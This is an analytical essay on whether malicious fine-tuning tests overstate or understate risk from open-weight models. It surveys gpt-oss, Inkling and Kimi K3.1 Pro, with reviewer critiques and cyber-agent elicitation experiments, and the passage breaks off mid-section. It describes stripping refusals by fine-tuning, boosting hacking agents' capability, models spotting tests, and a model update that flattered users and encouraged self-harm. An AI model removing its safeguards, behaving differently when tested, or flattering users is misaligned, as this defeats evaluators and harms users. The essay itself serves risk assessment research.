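# Do Malicious Fine-Tuning Tests Overstate or Understate the Risk from Released AI Model Weights?

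## What malicious fine-tuning tests measure, and what the dispute is about

In a malicious fine-tuning (MFT) test, the tester retrains an AI model to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks, then measures how capable it has become. The tasks come mostly from biology and computer security. A developer has reason to run such a test before publishing a model, because the developer cannot take it back once anyone can download and retrain it. The name comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who ran this test on OpenAI's gpt-oss model before the company released it.

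Researchers disagree about what the results mean. Some think the tests make a release look more dangerous than it is, since few real attackers have a tester's skill and a model cannot remove every obstacle they face. Others think the tests make it look less dangerous than it is, since someone with more money or a later method will get more capability from the same model. The two claims mostly concern different quantities, and both can be true of the same test.

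### What a developer publishes

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of its own numbers, called weights, and predicts the text that should come next. During training, a computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the predictions improve. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the weights contain what the model has learned, and that whoever has them can reuse or adapt the model. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download for free, run and change.

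Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen material, usually at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. In its simplest form, the model receives examples of good answers, and training adjusts its weights to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. This method doesn't need example answers, so it suits tasks where success is easy to check but a solution is hard to write out in advance, such as breaking into a practice computer system.

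Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The weights store this behavior, so more training can undo it. Performance also depends on the scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools (such as a web browser or command line), a memory of earlier steps and a way to work through long tasks. Elicitation is everything a person does to get the best performance out of a model, including training, tools, prompts and repeated attempts.

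A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on machines it controls, and customers use it over the internet, so the company can screen requests, close accounts and replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's closed models. After outsiders found the updated model excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month.

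A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer patch, monitor or withdraw the model. A corrected version helps only users who choose to install it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the model runs on the user's own hardware or on rented machines, where the developer sees nothing by default. Users can switch off any filter shipped with the weights, because it is a separate program. A hosting site can take down its copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but copies that people have already downloaded remain.

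### Why testers modify the model first

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated possible harm from how reliably the model refuses unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker has no reason to stick to. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer, so the score doesn't show what the weights contain.

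An attacker can change a model by removing its refusals or by training it to be more capable. Refusal removal stops the model declining harmful requests but teaches it nothing new. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Capability training aims to make the model better at the dangerous task itself. It is harder, because it requires suitable training material, engineering skill and computing power. A test score after refusal removal alone reflects roughly what the model could already do, while a score after capability training also depends on the tester's skill in improving the model.

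The two are harder to separate in practice than by definition. Much dangerous knowledge has ordinary uses, and Wallace and colleagues note that somebody who fine-tunes a model for general science or security work may unintentionally raise its dangerous capability. People who meant no harm may therefore have already done some of the capability training an attacker needs.

Most developers of open-weight models do not adapt their tests to account for the weights becoming public. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation approaches for such models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Most of the families met none of the four, and one met all of them.

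### Four quantities

"The risk of releasing this model" can mean at least four things.

Tested capability is the score that the evaluator's modified model reaches before release. It is the only one of the four that anybody knows on release day.

Eventual maximum capability is the most that anyone will ever get out of the same weights, with any method and any budget. This includes what the tester achieved, so an MFT test can match or understate eventual maximum capability but cannot overstate it unless the measurement is flawed. For instance, the score could be inflated if test questions had leaked into the training material. Apart from such flaws, anyone who thinks these tests overstate something must mean a different quantity.

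Capability in an actor's hands is what a particular person or group gets out of the weights with its own skill and money. Each actor has its own value, and most of these values may be well below the tester's score.

Harm is the damage that people actually suffer. To get from capability to harm takes a calculation, and SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published a standard form of it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, model risk with four factors: the number of actors who carry out a given type of attack, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every step of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a success. They estimate these separately for each scenario, and a scenario fixes who attacks, whom and how. Adapted to a single release, with one attempt for each person who tries, the calculation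 becomes a sum over groups of actors:

Expected harm = Σ over groups g of N_g × s_g × p_g(c_g) × D_g

Here N_g is the number of actors in group g, s_g the share who try, c_g the capability they reach with the model, p_g(c_g) their chance of success with that capability, and D_g the damage if they succeed.

An MFT test provides evidence about c only for attackers with the skill and budget that the tester imitates. Wallace and colleagues, for instance, imitated an attacker who had strong engineering skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. The test does not measure how many such attackers exist, how many of them want to try, or what happens after the model answers.

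### Who the actors are

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable way to divide the groups into four tiers. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with the Chinese developer Z.AI. Ordinary users rely on published tricks and off-the-shelf tools, and do not alter weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune and edit models with public software on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build scaffolds around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a developer's own team.

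Modified models can spread from one tier to another, and Tse and colleagues regard this as more important than any single tier. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download. In the formula, c for the lowest tier is therefore set by what its members can do themselves or by the best modified copy they can find and run, whichever is higher. But the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise just to run, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to concentrate among well-resourced actors.

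These tiers rank people by their ability to modify and run AI models, not by their knowledge of biology or experience of breaking into networks, so a trained virologist who has never fine-tuned a model counts as an ordinary user. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, distinguishes these abilities by describing an attacker with six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. According to Zhang, developers routinely leave their assumptions about these attributes unstated. When they do, a reader cannot tell which c a test has estimated.

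An example with invented numbers shows how one test can both understate and overstate risk. Suppose the tester's modified model scores 50 out of 100, a well-resourced group gets 70 from the same weights some years later, and ordinary users never get more than 20 in practice. Suppose also that a score of 50 would give anyone a 10% chance of success, and that someone calculates harm by assuming every actor has the tested capability.

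| Group | People | Share who try | Chance implied by the test | Actual chance | Expected successes implied by the test | Actual expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 1% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Well-resourced actors | 5 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | | | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The test understated eventual maximum capability by 20 points. If every success does the same damage, the calculation based on the test overstated harm nearly fourfold. If a success by the well-resourced group instead does ten times as much damage as one by an ordinary user, the calculation slightly understated harm, at 2.0 units against an actual 2.1. Whether it overstates or understates harm therefore depends on quantities the tester never measured.

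The other terms also change as capability rises. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), the SaferAI team applied the four factors to nine kinds of cyberattack, using estimates from experts and from language models standing in for them. In these estimates, no single factor accounted for most of the increase in risk from AI, and better models also led to more attackers, more attempts and larger losses. Nine human experts assessed one of the scenarios, and they disagreed much more about AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on the chance of success. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions. Still, the results suggest that harm is hard to infer from a capability score, because the experts agreed least about the factors such a score leaves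 out.

### Marginal and absolute risk

"Risk" can also mean either absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a capability once the model is released, including harm that existing models and tools already make possible. Marginal risk is the part the release adds, which is absolute risk minus the expected harm without the release.

Kapoor and colleagues made marginal risk, the risk that open models add, central to the debate on open weights. They ask an analyst to name the threat and the likely attackers, and to describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then gives evidence of what open models add, considers how defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier misuse studies this way and found the analysis incomplete in six. They let the analyst compare an open release with web search,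 closed models or a restricted release of the same model, and the marginal risk can differ with the baseline.

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline that changes as other models are released. If two developers publish equally capable models a week apart, the first release may carry a large marginal risk and the second almost none, even though either model would be equally useful to an attacker. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound. If each of ten releases raised total risk by 5%, each might look acceptable compared with the one before, but total risk would have risen by about 63%. A developer deciding about one model will naturally look at the marginal risk, but a government that has to prepare for attacks needs to know the absolute risk.

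### The two positions

The main statements of the sceptical position date from early 2024, before MFT tests had a name, and they concern safety testing of models in general. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that whether a model is safe depends mostly on the setting in which somebody uses it. A phishing email, for example, tricks its reader into opening a harmful link, but the email itself is ordinary. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model never receives. In the biological case, they argue that information on pathogens is already on the internet, and that the bottlenecks are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result, which may stay hard even with a capable model. Applied to MFT tests, the argument is that a high score may measure help with something that was not holding attackers back. Treating that score as a measure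 of danger would then overstate harm, and would overstate marginal risk even more if the same help was available elsewhere.

This is a strong argument about harm, but it has limits, which its authors partly accept. They agree that AI could also give some help with the hard steps, and that a few kinds of output, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any setting. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that only some protective measures belong at the level of the model, and that a blanket rule doesn't help anyone decide which ones. Judgements of risk can also go out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models for finding software vulnerabilities to be low, but they expected such judgements to change as models improved.

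Narayanan and Kapoor support testing for capability. They want testers to build better attack tools, as an early warning of what adversaries will soon be able to do. They also doubt that developers will do this well, because a developer who builds the strongest possible attack may have to admit to releasing a model that people can use for it. This is a reason to expect developers' own tests to understate eventual maximum capability, although Narayanan and Kapoor are best known for arguing that tests overstate harm.

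Casper and colleagues make the fullest technical case that the tests understate the risk. A test is done once, with the methods available at the time, but the weights remain available to people with later methods. Research on tampering has concentrated on fine-tuning, although people can also alter a model by deleting parts of it, merging it with another model or training a second model on its outputs. Simple changes sometimes raise performance well above what a developer advertised, and they say such "capability overhangs" are poorly understood in open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities before release. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show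 that it is safe". Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should judge open weights by what a well-resourced actor could extract, and should set the danger threshold lower than for a closed model.

This is hard to dispute as a claim about eventual maximum capability, but as a claim about harm it also assumes that either a few well-resourced actors can do great damage by themselves or their modified copies will reach many other people who can use them. Researchers on this side of the dispute do not treat that assumption as settled. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining training data limits attackers. Bengio and colleagues accept that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, though they still worry about highly motivated attackers.

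The two camps share members. Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and Peter Henderson signed both the 2024 paper on marginal risk and the 2026 paper on open technical problems, and Kapoor and Casper both belong to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The remaining disagreement is largely empirical. It concerns how much an attacker's chance of success rises when the model improves but the laboratory or the target network stays the same, and how quickly the best modified copies reach people who could not have made them.

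## Developers' own attacks on their models before release

OpenAI described its attack on gpt-oss in enough detail for readers to look for ways it could overstate or understate the risk. The company tested whether an attacker could train the model to reach High capability. Its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines this as capability that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues supplied the scores. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model had not reached High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI released the weights in August 2025.

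### The attack on gpt-oss

The testers worked on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release. Besides the seven-figure computing budget, they had specialist data and OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0% without lowering its scores on general science questions. An attacker with these resources could easily remove the safeguards, so the rest of the study is about what further training could add.

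For biology, the developers trained the model to search the web while it reasoned. They also gave it public question sets, in-house material built with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and laboratory protocols with planted errors. They included the protocols because early runs had shown that the model fell furthest short of human experts at debugging them.

The retrained model was strong on written knowledge and weak on troubleshooting. It passed the approximate expert score of 20% on long questions about how someone would create a biological threat. It beat o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, by one point on obscure hands-on knowledge, but scored below o3 on the other internal biology tests. In one of these, the model must find the fault in a published protocol, and OpenAI reports that no model it tested matched the 42% median of 19 PhD scientists. Another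 uses protocols that scientists had followed in their own laboratories and that are not online. Every model scored below 36.4% on that test, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran the retrained model on four more question sets. On average it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio's wider assessment also included design tasks and manual probing, and OpenAI says the retrained model fell short of o3 in reliability and depth in that assessment.

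For cybersecurity, the testers used capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which are security exercises solved by recovering a hidden string. They trained the model on 264 of them and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. They also tested it on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan an attack and carry it out from start to finish.

The training achieved very little. The professional CTF score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On the ranges, every model scored 0% without hints. The two OpenAI documents differ on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded, while the model card reports that no model solved any range. They tested slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the discrepancy. The testers also tried other ways to improve the model's performance, including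 training it on successful examples and having it choose the best of several next steps. None added more than four points.

### What a small gain can mean

These results weaken the argument that such tests overstate risk because most attackers lack OpenAI's skills. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to refusal removal and web browsing. Plenty of people can remove refusals, and the released model could already browse. In cybersecurity, the released model never refused the test tasks, so anyone able to run it had nearly the tested capability from the start. An attacker with a fraction of OpenAI's resources would probably have scored only a few points lower on these benchmarks, though perhaps more in biology, where OpenAI's own browsing data helped.

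It is harder to tell whether the attack brought gpt-oss close to its eventual maximum capability or whether a better attack would have achieved more. In the cyber runs, the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. It did not try to search the web in 74% of attempts. Wallace and colleagues reason that practice on security problems could add little because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to work through tasks with tools.

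Poor handling of time and tools explains the result, but that isn't reassuring about the future. A better scaffold or an advance in general training might fix this weakness, and the person who fixes it needs no knowledge of hacking. In the model card, OpenAI describes its CTF results as likely lower bounds because more scaffolding or better elicitation could raise them substantially.

The 0% scores on the cyber ranges are even less informative, because a model scores 0% whether it fails at the first step of an attack or the last. The scores therefore cannot show whether the training brought gpt-oss any closer to success.

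### Which way each choice pushes the estimate

Each of the testers' choices could make the result too high or too low, depending on what a reader wants to estimate.

| Choice in the gpt-oss test | Quantity affected | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own training system | Capability in most actors' hands | Overstates |
| Expert-built and in-house data | Capability in most actors' hands | Overstates |
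| Twelve attempts at each CTF task | Capability in the hands of an attacker who must avoid notice | Overstates |
| Small training sets with gaps | Eventual maximum capability | Understates |
| Simple scaffolds | Eventual maximum capability | Understates |
| Filtered documents left out | Eventual maximum capability | Understates, by an unknown amount |
| No large-scale retraining | Eventual maximum capability | Understates |
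| Rival open-weight models tested without MFT | Marginal risk | Overstates |
| Closed-model baseline with refusals removed | Marginal risk | Understates |

The first two rows describe advantages that few attackers have. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of the biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. They also used o3, a stronger model than the one they were attacking, to insert the errors in the protocols. The results suggest, though, that these advantages raised scores less than one might expect.

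The third row concerns OpenAI's scoring of the CTF tasks, which counted a task as solved if at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. This is a fair measure for an attacker searching for flaws in a copy of a program at home, where failures go unnoticed, but it can overstate the threat to a live network, where each failure may raise an alarm. Wallace and colleagues make the same distinction about their estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional tasks.

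The training sets were small because data on dangerous skills needs careful selection by specialists. The cyber set covered cryptography well but contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, which are among the most valuable things an attacker can find. The scaffolds gave the model little more than a browser or a command line. Earlier research had shown that scaffolds can do better when they keep track of progress and hand parts of a task to other copies of a model. The testers tried using more computation in both fields. In biology, they had many copies of the model answer the same multiple-choice question and took the most common answer, which didn't help. This is some evidence against easy gains of that kind, but little evidence about scaffolds nobody tried.

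The least certain factor is how much capability an attacker could add by training gpt-oss on the kind of material OpenAI filtered out. Before training the model, OpenAI removed documents containing hazardous biological knowledge and cut several biology datasets by about half. The testers did not train the model on such material afterwards. Wallace and colleagues list doing so as a possible source of further capability, since many harmful tasks depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

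Wallace and colleagues also have evidence that points the other way. OpenAI's closed model o4-mini performs about as well as gpt-oss on general benchmarks, and OpenAI had not made the same cut to its biology data. If the cut had done much damage, o4-mini should have been better at biology, but the two models scored about the same once the testers had removed the refusals from both. Wallace and colleagues take this as a hint that an attacker could not easily improve gpt-oss by training it on more biology data. This evidence is weak because the models differ in other ways, and Wallace and colleagues don't say whether o4-mini had learned from the hazardous documents that gpt-oss never saw. If it hadn't, the comparison shows only that halving the ordinary biology data made little difference.

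The last two rows affect only the estimate of marginal risk. OpenAI compared its retrained model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese developers, but it did not retrain them, and in most of the comparisons they had no web browser. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimate what an attacker could get from these models, which makes gpt-oss appear to add more risk than it did.

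The comparison with o3 understates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do with the public version of o3. In biology, the testers used a version of o3 without refusals to represent an attacker who tricks the public version or splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. This sets an upper limit on what someone could get from o3. A real attacker may get less, and OpenAI can close the account.

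OpenAI's baseline also changed during testing. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, but then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI says these two had advanced far enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art in biology. However, gpt-oss beat all three models on the unpublished laboratory protocols by a statistically significant margin, both before and after the retraining, and Wallace and colleagues concede that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability.

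### What outside reviewers could change

OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise its method before the release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. This outside review is some check on the conflict of interest that Narayanan and Kapoor point to. METR (2025) later published an account of its part.

METR read an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the method, but it did not run the attack itself. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, dealt with elicitation or additional evaluations, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Under those terms, which are understandable shortly before a release, reviewers could catch a badly chosen setting or a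 faulty benchmark, but they could hardly ask for a large new collection of expert data or for months of retraining. The lack of such data and training is the most likely reason the test would understate eventual maximum capability.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. METR's table lists eight as implemented by OpenAI, including five of the urgent ones, but its text says OpenAI reported implementing nine. In its published count for all three reviewers, OpenAI lists 22 recommendations and says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had called urgent.

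METR's recommendations focused on the published-protocol test because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. This benchmark alone might therefore determine a model's classification. In response to the reviews, OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the benchmark, which had overstated models' abilities. It also added the protocols with planted errors to the training data and built the second troubleshooting test from material that was not online. These changes made the attack stronger where the results were most likely to affect the decision, and the retrained model still fell short of the experts.

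OpenAI turned down three of the urgent recommendations. The first was to run every evaluation with a stronger scaffold, in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little from a full rerun, so the gap left by simple scaffolds remained in most of the tests. The second was to drop the published-protocol test from the criteria for High, on the grounds that it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because nothing else gave the same information. The third was to examine how far an open model could fill the gaps left by a closed model's refusals. OpenAI replied that this would reveal little about truly malicious tasks, because most of its tests use harmless stand-in questions that closed models seldom refuse. That reply is reasonable, but it also implies that the tests reveal little about attackers who combine models.

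METR's main remaining complaint is that OpenAI has not published what a model must score to count as High. The company told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds it fixed before seeing the results, but it did not share them, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. Outsiders can therefore check the relative claims, that gpt-oss performed close to o3 and to rival open models, but not the claim that decided the release, that the retrained model stayed below High. They also can't tell how far below it was. Any of the choices in the table that understate risk could matter a great deal if the margin was small, though none may matter if it was large.

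METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. OpenAI asked METR to edit the passage about these thresholds by removing a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions did not change.

The most important limit, which METR mentions in a footnote, is that METR was not asked to consider actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, whether they raised the model's dangerous capability deliberately or by accident. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the new weights for others to use, which OpenAI's threat model leaves out.

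The example is quite ordinary, because troubleshooting laboratory work was the skill gpt-oss most lacked, and a biology company would happily pay to improve it. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so the new version might also refuse less often without anyone intending it. In such a case, the MFT test would understate both the eventual maximum capability and the capability available to anyone who downloads the new version.

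### How far open-weight models have moved since

The gpt-oss scores come from an open-weight model released in August 2025 and are a poor guide to what people can download now. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 19.0% with tools. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), published less than a year later, reports 46.0% for Inkling, the company's own open-weight model, and 54.7% for GLM 5.2, a Chinese one. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4%, compared with 77.6% for Inkling and about 80% for the best open-weight models in the same comparison. These gaps are large enough to be meaningful even though the companies ran the tests in different ways.

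Open-weight models also no longer fail outright at simulated cyberattacks. No version of gpt-oss could get through a cyber range unaided. In British and American government tests that NIST has published, the open-weight model Kimi K3 on average reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The Decoder reports that it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two models were tested on different ranges with different scoring, so the results don't show how much open-weight models have improved.

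In 2025, OpenAI could say that its retrained model was roughly level with other open-weight models and also below its High capability threshold. A developer that reports the same parity in 2026 is comparing its model with much stronger ones, so the absolute risk could be much greater even if the finding about marginal risk is the same. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at the same pace, even small open-source models might reach High.

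### Inkling: refusals removed, no skills added

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released Inkling in July 2026 and a smaller version soon afterwards. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a fine-tuning study meant to elicit worst-case capabilities, but the study was narrower than that description suggests. The company trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its tests for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports that the variants gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

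This test removed the model's refusals. The account mentions no additional training in biology or hacking, and the model card also describes "refusal-suppressed variants" intended to estimate latent capability. Neither document gives the variants' scores, so readers can't tell how close the comparison was. The company also gave four outside organisations early access, and one of them, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in the same fields. The outside testers found nothing that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow.

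The gpt-oss results suggest that skipping further training may matter little, at least when a developer has already trained its model heavily, since refusal removal and browsing accounted for most of what OpenAI gained. But that was one model in 2025, and OpenAI knew this only because it had tried the further training. Thinking Machines has shown roughly what someone gets from Inkling by removing its safeguards. That is useful evidence of what a moderately skilled person could do with the model, but it probably understates the model's eventual maximum capability.

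Inkling was not among the most capable models, so Thinking Machines mainly asked whether releasing it would add material risk beyond that of models people could already download. The company says that finding no advance in dangerous capability is important but not sufficient, and that it also considered whether Inkling would make existing capability easier to use. Inkling's hardware requirements give some protection against that, because it needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory even in compressed form, whereas gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor. However, other companies rent out access to Inkling, and Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker that lets customers fine-tune models on its machines with their own data and training methods. Tinker is a poor choice for attackers because the company can monitor it and cut off customers. But services like it mean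 that a skilled person no longer needs a training system like OpenAI's to do serious fine-tuning, which weakens the first row of the table as a reason to think that MFT tests overstate the capability most actors could obtain.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: hacking data removed, restoration untested

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, tried to reduce the hacking ability of the weights themselves. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduces the new model as a version of K3 with substantially more post-training, the training done after a model has learned from its main body of text. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a close reading of the October announcement, Maier (2026) explains that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training increased. Moonshot had not set out to build a hacking model, and it traced the rise to security material in its general training data and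 security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Before the open release, it removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test in which the model attacks recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. A build without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. As Maier says, this is a rare comparison of a model with and without such data, but the effect is modest, since a model that succeeds at four in five of these tasks is still very capable. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older K3 had scored 33.3% on the same test and that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%.

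So the cut took K3.1 Pro from ahead of that rival to slightly behind it. This fits Moonshot's stated aim. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company aims not to release open weights that advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability. Moonshot measures that frontier partly against closed models that have been public for at least three months. As with OpenAI's use of o3, this baseline may understate marginal risk, because a closed model has an operator who can watch for misuse.

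The jump from 33.3% also casts doubt on the conclusion, drawn from gpt-oss, that further training adds little in cybersecurity. K3 was already an open-weight model, and more training on the same base raised the score by 48 points without the security data and by 57 points with it. This was not an MFT test of K3, because the developer's own team did the training, presumably with far more computing power than the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined. Moonshot also changed the data at an earlier stage, so it may have started from a version that outsiders never had. Still, the gain shows how much a well-resourced actor might add to a model after its release, and most of it came from general training. If the same is possible with published weights, a test of K3 as released would have greatly understated its eventual maximum capability.

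To learn whether the removal lasts, Moonshot would have to train the released model on security tasks again and record how much skill returned and what the training cost. Maier, Constantin and AsiaOne mention no such test in their accounts of the announcement. The unfiltered build, a closely related model whose training included the missing data, scored 90.5%, which suggests roughly what an attacker might reach. An attacker may even exceed that score, because Moonshot was not trying to maximise hacking skill. Without a restoration test, the 81.0% score, like a refusal rate, describes only the model as the developer shipped it.

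## Experiments on how much more capability an attacker can add

A developer's test gives the score one team reached with one attack. To find out how much more an attacker could achieve, researchers start from the same weights and vary the number of attempts, instructions, scaffold, computing budget and training data. Several groups have done this since 2025, mostly in cybersecurity. The gains they report range from almost nothing to nearly doubling the original score. Much of that variation comes from how hard the tasks were and how the researchers counted success.

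### Five improvements for under $36

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much capability an attacker could add with eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor. Renting one for that long costs less than $36. The imagined attacker had no stronger model to learn from and no expert advice. The researchers used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model, in a scaffold that let it run commands and submit answers.

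Wei and colleagues used three sets of CTF tasks. InterCode CTF comes from a competition for high-school students. NYU CTF is at university level and Cybench draws on professional competitions, according to *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025). Wei and colleagues discarded ten faulty InterCode tasks, kept 54 for practice and tested the agent on the other 36.

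The experiments tested five ways an attacker could improve an agent. The attacker can run the agent again after a failure or let each run continue for more steps. The model can also study its failed run and write itself better instructions for the next attempt. Before an attack, the attacker can train the model on its own successful runs at practice tasks, or have it redesign its scaffold's workflow and keep the version that does best on practice tasks.

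| Improvement | Tasks failed before (of 36) | Tasks failed after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts | 15.1 | 7.0 |
| Ten attempts, with new instructions after each failure | 16.2 | 6.7 |
| 30 steps per run instead of 20 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Training on 33 successful runs | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Redesigned workflow | 16.2 | 13.2 |

These are averages over repeated runs, and Wei and colleagues calculated the first row differently, so its starting point differs slightly from the others.

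The original agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt. With ten attempts and new instructions after each failure, it solved about 81%, a rise of 23 percentage points, or 40% of the original score. The headline gain of more than 40% is for the same method with the full budget, which allowed up to 15 attempts. Repeating the attempts without new instructions raised the score almost as much, so most of the gain did not depend on changing the instructions.

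The result for self-training is doubtful. Wei and colleagues write that the model trained on its own successes consistently beat the original on the test tasks, but their count of failures shows no improvement. When they trained it for longer, it got stuck repeating itself twice as often.

The 40% figure also comes from InterCode, the easiest of the three tests. The original agent solved about 6% of Cybench tasks per run and about 3% of NYU CTF tasks, and lengthening the runs from 20 to 30 steps barely changed either number. Wei and colleagues tried new instructions, self-training and workflow redesign only on InterCode.

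Hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because a recovered flag or access to a locked account shows at once that an attempt worked. The attacker can automatically discard failures and keep successes as training examples, without an expert to grade them. A model can also write a hundred versions of a laboratory protocol in an hour, but somebody has to run the experiments to learn which of them work.

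Repetition is much less useful against a target that keeps track of failed attempts, which Wei and colleagues call a stateful target. A login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, and a network may block an address after a suspicious request. An attacker on a live network may get only one try, in which case only a longer run or improvements made beforehand can help. The best of these in the table, the redesigned workflow, solved three more tasks out of 36, a gain of about 8 percentage points. The 40% figure therefore overstates the capability available to an attacker who must break into a live system unnoticed, although such an attacker can sometimes build a replica of the target to practise on.

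None of the improvements requires much knowledge of hacking, so Wei and colleagues argue that these improvements could also help less sophisticated attackers. They reviewed seven earlier evaluations, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and none included new instructions, self-training or workflow redesign. At a minimum, they want testers to raise the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped.

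### What another attempt is worth

Testers report the effect of repetition as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a task. They usually record more than k attempts and use all of them:

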